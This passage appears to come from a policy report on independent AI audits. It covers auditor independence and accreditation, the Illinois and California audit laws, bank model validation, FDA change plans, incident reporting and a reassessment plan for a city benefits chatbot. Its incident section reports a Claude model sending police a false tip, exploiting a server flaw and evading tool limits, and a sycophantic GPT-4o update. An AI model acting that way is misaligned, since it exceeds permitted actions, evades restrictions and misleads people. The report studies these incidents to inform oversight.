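For frontier developers, a levy seems the best of these options, provided that an independent body also assigns the auditors. If developers paid into a common fund but chose their own auditors, the auditors would still have the same reason to please them. Even a levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $2 million a year from a developer with sales of $20 billion, enough for an audit at Level 2 on the estimates above. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they call for progress by the end of 2026 in moving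 away from direct payment.

Auditors' own investments can also compromise their independence. Many AI specialists own shares in the companies they would audit, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. These are reasonable compromises while the field is small.

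A cap on each client's share of fees is harder to apply. An audit firm that works only for frontier developers would need seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one's share below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to hire it. The firm could meet the cap more easily by also taking on hospitals, banks and cities.

### Accreditation and the people it could exclude

Choosing an auditor would be easier if a trusted body had checked the candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for individual auditors, extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity, and accreditation for auditing organisations. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that accreditation needs to be backed by regular rechecks of auditors' work. Auditors there could already lose their certificates, but they reported much more honestly once someone repeated a sample of their readings.

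Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in AI assurance and related fields. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. That is a good reason to give the job to a body that doesn't sell audits or training. One interviewee said that some existing certificates "just look nice", while others show real ability, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Certificates may also go out of date quickly. Another interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

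The same problem affects audit standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards can do harm by giving people outdated and inconsistent rules. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, and point out that people harmed by algorithms rarely help write the standards. A board would adapt faster than a written standard, but it could let large developers and audit firms agree on tests that are easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues would limit this risk by giving people from outside both industries a significant share of the seats.

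Accreditation could also shut out critics. Groves and colleagues warn that narrow requirements, or a demand for previous professional experience, would limit who can take part. A claimants' group or a university researcher may not be able to afford the training, and may not want to join a profession whose members depend on developers for work. Yet such outsiders have found many of the most important problems. ProPublica's reporters needed no licence to examine COMPAS. Financial Times journalists questioned Wirecard's accounts while EY was approving them, and the Guardian exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data while PwC was assessing Facebook.

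The solution is to require accreditation only for certain work. A regulator can reasonably require it of anyone who signs an audit opinion that investors or public bodies will rely on, just as some states are considering registration for AI auditors. Nobody should need it to test a public system, publish the results or receive legal protection for good-faith research. Unaccredited specialists could also work under a lead auditor who signs the report and takes responsibility for it, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

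### How many auditors are there?

There is no agreed qualification for auditors, so nobody can count how many are qualified. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Many more people can do ordinary security audits, but far fewer know how to test the protections around a model's parameters.

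A few hundred specialists could carry out only a limited number of audits. If ten developers each needed an audit at Level 2, and each audit took 15 people six months, the work would fill 75 full-time jobs for a year. Most of the specialists already have other work, and those in government may not be available for private audits. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover most developers at the lower levels by drawing on universities and large accounting or security firms, but could not audit every developer at the highest level.

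Liability may further reduce the supply of auditors. An audit firm that earns $500,000 from a developer could face a lawsuit for many times that sum if its report causes the developer's share price to fall. The firm might sensibly refuse the riskiest clients, which are the ones that most need an audit. Legal protection for careful auditors would help, but it should not cover negligent ones, or the public could be unable to hold anyone responsible.

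The city's task is easier because auditing its chatbot doesn't require specialists in biological weapons or hidden training runs. A welfare rights adviser could mark the answers, and a statistician from a local university could design the sample. Neither is likely to have a certificate in AI assurance, so the contract should not require one.

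## Writing an audit requirement into law

The city can require an audit in its contract with the software firm, but it can't impose one on the American company that trained the model. A legislature can impose that requirement by law. Illinois became the first US state to do so when it passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Other governments have chosen weaker measures or are still debating.

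| Text | Force in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit of each large frontier developer |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 1 January 2029 | Public register of AI auditors, with rules on independence |
| California SB 813 | Binding on a state agency, with a deadline of 1 January 2028; voluntary for companies | Official status for "independent verification organizations" |
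| Virginia HB 797 | Binding on a legislative commission | Study of how to license auditors |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Independent audits of the largest companies' models |
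| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Checks twice a year by federally licensed organisations |

News coverage has blurred these differences. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or operate AI. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to be audited. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California bills, groups Virginia with those states. Virginia has so far ordered only a study, which could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

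### Whom the duty covers

The Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company it covers, with revenue just over $500 million, about 0.2% of its revenue. The same audit could bankrupt a start-up, so a size test is defensible here even though a developer's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses.

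Vietnam's audit requirement depends on how a system is used. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that high-risk systems there need a conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes. A similar rule could cover the benefits chatbot, which falls outside the Illinois law.

Voluntary schemes cover only the companies that join. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made the White House commitments, but Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025.

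### Measuring a company against its own promises

Illinois mostly lets large developers set the criteria for their own audits. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor then checks whether the developer has "substantially complied".

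The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the framework, the public reports on new models and a few related duties. The protections for whistleblowers are in another section, so the auditor has no duty to find out whether the company punished an employee who complained. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations, and Cooley does much the same.

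The larger problem is that a company with a vague or lenient framework can easily pass its audit. Suppose company A promises to hold back any model that helps novices complete more than 20% of the steps in a weapons test, and to have outsiders run the test. Company B promises to "consider the results of appropriate testing". The outsiders are late, so A uses its own staff and releases the model on time. Its auditor will probably have to report a material deviation, and the state can seek a penalty, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. B hardly tests its model before releasing it, and passes its audit. A's lawyers then have a good reason to word next year's framework more like B's.

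A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On one reading, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and wait almost a month to publish the change and its reasons, and the auditor would judge the release by the new threshold.

The White House accord has the same weakness, and its timetable is odd. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor could therefore start work before there are standards to measure the company against. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

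Singer and colleagues make a serious case for letting companies write their own frameworks. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people unprotected. Under the "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify what the companies say about those practices. This produces evidence for better rules later. The approach works only if companies make claims specific enough to verify, and the Illinois law gives them a reason to avoid such claims.

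One reply is to have a public body set minimum standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June draft of a California bill that would have created a seven-member state commission to write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have shown whether a system met the law, and an "advanced safety standard" whether it went well beyond that. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission. A state agency will write criteria for choosing verification organisations, but the law sets no minimum standard for the models those organisations assess.

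Legislators could also ask the auditor to judge the quality of the framework. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a licensed organisation would assess the "adequacy" of the developer's framework as well as the developer's compliance with it. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that an evaluator should say publicly whether it disagrees with the developer's overall rating of each risk. Under either rule, B's framework would count against B.

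A more modest fix, which needs no commission, would be a law requiring every framework to name, for each danger, the test, the result that would stop a release and the person who decides. An auditor could check for those entries in an afternoon. A company could still choose a weak threshold, but everyone could see it and compare it with other companies' thresholds.

### Who may audit

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The Act also doesn't say whether an auditor may sell consulting to the developer.

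California's rules are more detailed. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bans auditors from checking their own work, which would have prohibited Arthur Andersen's arrangement with Enron. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job with the client relevant to the audit's subject. The rule on auditors going to work for clients became much weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can join the client as soon as the audit ends.

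Registration gives buyers little evidence of an auditor's ability. Applicants supply contact details, any certificates they hold, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures, but do not have to pass an exam. SB 813 adds a separate, higher tier for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

The register's fees could also exclude small organisations by accident. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency set fees that cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors shared a bill of $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a university group could hardly afford. The state could prevent this by scaling the fee to an auditor's income. Critics who work for themselves, such as a journalist testing a public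 chatbot, should not need to register, because the ban on unregistered auditors applies to people who assess internal controls on somebody else's behalf.

Signatories to the EU code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, had proposed outside assessment by default, with an exception only if a similar four-week search failed. The search exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators. The exception for models as safe as one already assessed is riskier, because the developer is the first to judge whether its new model qualifies.

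### What the auditor sees and what the public reads

Illinois gives the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. It doesn't mention access to the models themselves or interviews with staff, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. The developer may also require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these precautions make sense for material that could help a thief or a terrorist. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding a year later, and California requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. Someone who audits a company under both states' laws may be unable to follow the developer's restrictions and still keep the evidence California requires.

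Two proposals would give auditors broader powers. The draft Great American AI Act would give them timely access to staff as well as records. Anthropic's proposal would let them use the developer's most capable models, ask questions, and publish anything except confidential information.

The final Illinois text still requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The auditor has no say in this. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a useful check that takes little work.

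Even the state gets only the redacted report. The Act lets the Attorney General and the emergency management agency request access to it "with redactions". The Attorney General may be able to get the rest through a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a problem. Legislators elsewhere should give the regulator the full report and the public the redacted one. The EU code is closer to this, since developers send outside evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office.

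In California, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client but does not address publication. Under SB 813, verification organisations report to the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

### What a bad report triggers

In Illinois, an unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequences. The auditor must recommend improvements where applicable, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them or explain why it hasn't. Audits under the Digital Services Act have their own faults, but that law at least requires a company to respond in writing to its auditor's recommendations.

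The Attorney General can sue over the underlying violation and seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The maximum penalty for skipping the first audit is about what a moderately thorough audit costs. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

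The first useful Illinois reports may also take some time to appear. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who started immediately would have almost no record to examine. A developer could hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish the report in 2029.

Auditors who make mistakes face even fewer consequences in Illinois, where the Act requires the lead auditor to sign the report but sets no penalty for carelessness. California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. The draft Great American AI Act most closely resembles the regime for accountants. Under it, a federal centre would license the auditors, receive their results, refer violations for enforcement and suspend or revoke licences. None of these texts requires anyone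 to repeat a sample of an auditor's tests, though such rechecks were among the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

SB 813 began as a very different bill. An early draft, whose digest is included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations certify AI models with the Attorney General's approval. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

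Supporters of such a shield argue that companies would volunteer for scrutiny if they got something in return. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, wanted private experts to do work that a slow-moving agency might do badly, and developers seeking the shield would have hired them. But an injured person would have had to prove that the developer had not taken enough care, while the developer and its certifier held the evidence. Developers would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since a certificate from any approved organisation would have given them the same protection in court. PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective over a two-year period during which the Guardian first reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Under a similar shield, that assessment could have made it harder for users to sue.

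The legislature removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Either the developer or the injured person can use the audit report as evidence in court.

The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. If companies share their frank findings only with their lawyers, the public will learn little from the reports. A better, narrower protection would be for the state to waive its own penalty for faults that a company discloses and repairs within, say, 90 days, without limiting what an injured person can claim.

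### Federal override

State audit laws might not last. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers while Illinois was considering its own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress could override such laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

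Companies reasonably object to paying for several audits with different criteria. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until their shared rules work as a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In September 2026 the company also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The governors of Illinois and California both criticise the federal government for doing too little, and California's Governor Newsom has asked for "robust, national regulations".

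Under a sensible compromise in the Illinois Act, a developer can comply with a federal rule instead if that rule requires audits and incident reports at least as strict as the Act's. Breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking Illinois law. Congress could adopt the same test, overriding the Illinois audit only if an equal or better one replaces it. This would save money without abolishing the audit requirement.

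### The case for and against a mandate

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argue that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without standard procedures, rules of conduct or enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee thinks legislators cut audit duties out of SB 53 and out of bills on companion chatbots and health care for this reason. The committee was not neutral, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405, which is meant to solve that problem. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology sees benefits in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest, but agrees that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

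Soder and Oueslati reply that a mandate would create the missing profession, because evaluators would enter a market with guaranteed customers. They add that a carmaker can insist on certificates from its suppliers, while a small company that builds on a large developer's model must accept what the developer offers or go without. The benefits chatbot's software firm is in that position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified third parties to test them and the government to have the power to block a release. In 2024, Anthropic was still recommending experiments before anyone settled on a design. Developers that already pay for outside reviews would gain if their rivals had to pay too, but that is no reason to reject the argument.

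Critics of mandates also worry about capture, where the companies under audit shape the rules. In Illinois, each framework must address how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices", and concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Excluding developers would deprive the state of people who understand the systems, so it would be safer to publish each company's requests and reserve some seats for outsiders.

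Companies this large can afford audits, and a shortage of auditors is a reason to phase in the requirement, as Illinois has done. A better objection is that many readers will take "substantially complied" to mean "safe", as some employers and vendors did with New York City's bias audits. California requires auditors to list what they did not assess and which evidence they could not get, but lets the client keep the report private. Illinois requires publication but no such list. The next state to write an audit law should require both, with the list on the first page of the report.

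## Keeping an assessment valid as the model changes

Illinois will require an audit once a year, but the firm behind the benefits chatbot may change the chatbot every week. A new version of the model can answer the same question differently. Editing an instruction may improve the advice on housing support but worsen the advice on child benefit. If the firm adds a tool that submits forms, the chatbot can submit an incorrect application as well as give a wrong answer. An audit's conclusions can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed, for example if a refugee charity starts sending its clients to the chatbot and the original test questions no longer resemble the ones people ask.

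Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. The chatbot's auditor could write on the first page that the conclusion holds for at most 12 months, and only for a named model version, a dated set of instructions, a list of tools and a described group of users.

### How much behaviour shifts between versions

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Anyone could delete the marks, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become worse at programming. But a company whose software ran the code directly would have found its product broken, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

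In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version's replies were so flattering that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Results from the usual tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. A benefits chatbot with the same fault might agree with an eligible resident who writes, "I suppose I can't claim, then?"

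Behaviour can also improve. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said the models' disregard for possible real harm had changed considerably in later generations, according to SecurityWeek. A customer still has to test the new version, because the developer may not have measured the behaviour that matters to them.

### Model validation in banks

US banks have long used models for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to keep a list of their models, have each model validated by people who had not built it, monitor models in use and review them at least once a year. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model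 Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of these practices but no longer calls for a review at least once a year.

The bank's model inventory should contain enough about each model for the bank to understand the models' risks, individually and together. For language models, the most useful entry would be the exact version behind each application. When a developer withdraws a version used by both the bank's complaints tool and its call summaries, the bank can see at once that both need retesting.

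Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may adjust or rebuild it. The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio run from London, after the office that wanted the model hurried them. Staff had to run it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the measured volatility. This made the portfolio look safer than it was, and it lost about $6 billion that year.

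A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving", which seems a better reason to monitor them than to leave them out. The exclusion has limited legal effect, because the guidance is not enforceable for any model, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI "in the near future", but the regulators were still planning it in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

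Banks publish little about how they validate language models that they cannot inspect. Going by the guidance on other bought-in models, a bank whose supplier keeps the code and data secret can still test the product on the bank's own cases, compare it with another model, document any adjustments the bank makes and keep checking the results. A bank that wants a language model to sort complaints could run that model and a second one on 400 complaints that staff have already sorted, then have staff study every disagreement.

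These tests validate the application but not the model. Nobody at the bank can explain why the model sorts a complaint correctly, so nobody can predict which kind of complaint it will get wrong. The guidance advises banks that urgently need a model before validation is complete to limit its use, warn the people who rely on it and watch it more closely. Banks would do well to treat a language model as if its validation were never complete.

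### Approving changes in advance

A US maker of medical devices generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the maker should list the planned changes, set out how it will make and test each one and what results the tests must show, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a small number of specific changes. A maker that departs significantly from the plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one can be illegal.

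One example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

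A general-purpose model is much harder to fit into such a plan because its developer may change thousands of behaviours at once without knowing which ones a device maker relies on. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan can include only changes the maker foresees when applying, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not let the maker replace the model without restriction.

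The FDA has cleared at least one device that talks to patients through a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc, which helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, received clearance in December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the application included a change plan. But the language model only handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. If the city likewise uses a fixed calculator for eligibility, a new model version could garble the explanation but couldn't change the calculator's arithmetic. The city would still have to test whether the model passes the right household details to the calculator.

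In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the agency's questions, including how device makers should detect changes to another company's model. One idea is a voluntary "master file" on the model, which would help the FDA review devices built on it. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that these are topics for discussion, not policy.

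Advance approval therefore suits an application better than the model underneath it. The city could agree now that the firm may move to a later version of the same model if that version passes a stated set of tests while the old one keeps running. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that European law requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so the city should name the tests and pass marks in its technical file.

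### Reporting accidents and near misses

Nobody can plan for every change, so organisations also need to hear about unexpected problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

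Two years later the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Staff remove names from the reports and send out warnings. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common a mistake is, but they can reveal a danger before anyone dies.

| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline |
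|---|---|---|
| US accident reporting | Aircraft accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mistakes and near misses; voluntary | Ten days, to qualify for protection from most penalties |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
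| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident |

The two AI laws mainly cover serious harm, so they are much closer to accident reporting than to the NASA scheme. California's law does cover one kind of near miss, when a model deceives its developer outside a test to escape control, and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

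An incident in Philadelphia falls outside these definitions. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and used the page's form to report having seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

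Anthropic had tested and released this model in October 2025. If those tests had revealed the danger, the company would presumably have barred the model from submitting forms nine months later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

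Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring detects such behaviour.

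The police would not necessarily have learned of the incident sooner under a stricter reporting law. In both states, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely searches its records can take months to report one without being late. Searches can also miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached real systems, it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found them in August, while collecting material for METR, and discovered a break-in from January. Legislators should therefore also require developers to search their logs at set intervals.

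The city can run a small version of the NASA scheme. Every wrong "no" that a caseworker catches is a near miss. Caseworkers could report each one in two minutes, without being blamed, to someone who doesn't manage them. The ten cities in the shared audit fund could then exchange these reports.

However, incident reports are a poor way to notice a gradual loss of performance, so the city has to measure it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a loss because it is not a reportable event.

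### A reassessment plan for the benefits chatbot

The firm should log every change and classify it before making it:

| Change | Response | What the city or firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Faster server; corrected spelling on the start page | No action | Record the change |
| New benefit amount or deadline | Part of the tests | Repeat the questions on that benefit, plus 50 on other subjects |
| Edited instructions or filters | Part of the tests | Repeat all the standard questions and the known attacks |
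| New version of the same model | Part of the tests | Compare old and new versions on all the standard questions; repeat the bias tests; order 20 hours of red teaming |
| Another developer's model | New assessment | Start again, including data protection |
| Tool that submits forms or reads residents' records | New assessment | Study what the chatbot could now do wrong, and test it with dummy accounts |
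| New use or new group of users | New assessment | Assess that use or group before launch |

The firm has an incentive to call a change minor, so the city should check a sample of the log and treat doubtful cases as the more serious kind. Small changes can also add up, so the firm should repeat the standard questions every three months, even if no single change requires it.

When comparing two versions, the firm should check individual answers as well as the total score. Both versions might get 480 of 500 questions right, or 96%, but the new one may have corrected 15 old errors and made 15 new ones, and the new errors could all be on questions about carers.

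Some measurements should end the old conclusion even if the log shows no change:

| Measurement | Expected | The conclusion lapses at |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among 300 real ones that caseworkers mark each month | 12 | 20 |
| Refusals that caseworkers overturn each month | 15 | 24 |
| Planted wrong refusals that caseworkers miss, out of 100 a year | 10 at most | 11 |
| Share of questions on subjects missing from the tests | 5% | 10% |
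| Residents who lose a payment because of the chatbot in a year | 25 at most | 26 |

The second row comes from the safety case, in which caseworkers catch 180 wrong refusals a year, or 15 a month. That number may fall only because caseworkers have begun to defer to the chatbot, and the planted errors would reveal this.

The monthly limit in the first row detects large increases in the error rate more reliably than small ones. If the true rate stays at 4%, chance alone will produce 20 or more wrong answers in about 2% of months, or about one false alarm every four years. If the rate doubles to 8%, the city has about an 83% chance of noticing in the first month, but if it rises to 5%, the chance is only about 12%. The city should therefore also check the total for the year. Among 3,600 answers, a 5% rate would produce about 180 errors instead of 144, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

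When a limit is reached, the city should switch off the affected use, such as eligibility estimates, and leave the rest running while it investigates. If a new model version caused the problem, the firm can go back to the old one, but only while the developer still offers it. The contract should therefore require the firm to tell the city as soon as the developer announces that it will retire a version. The city should also keep enough phone staff to manage without the chatbot for a few weeks.
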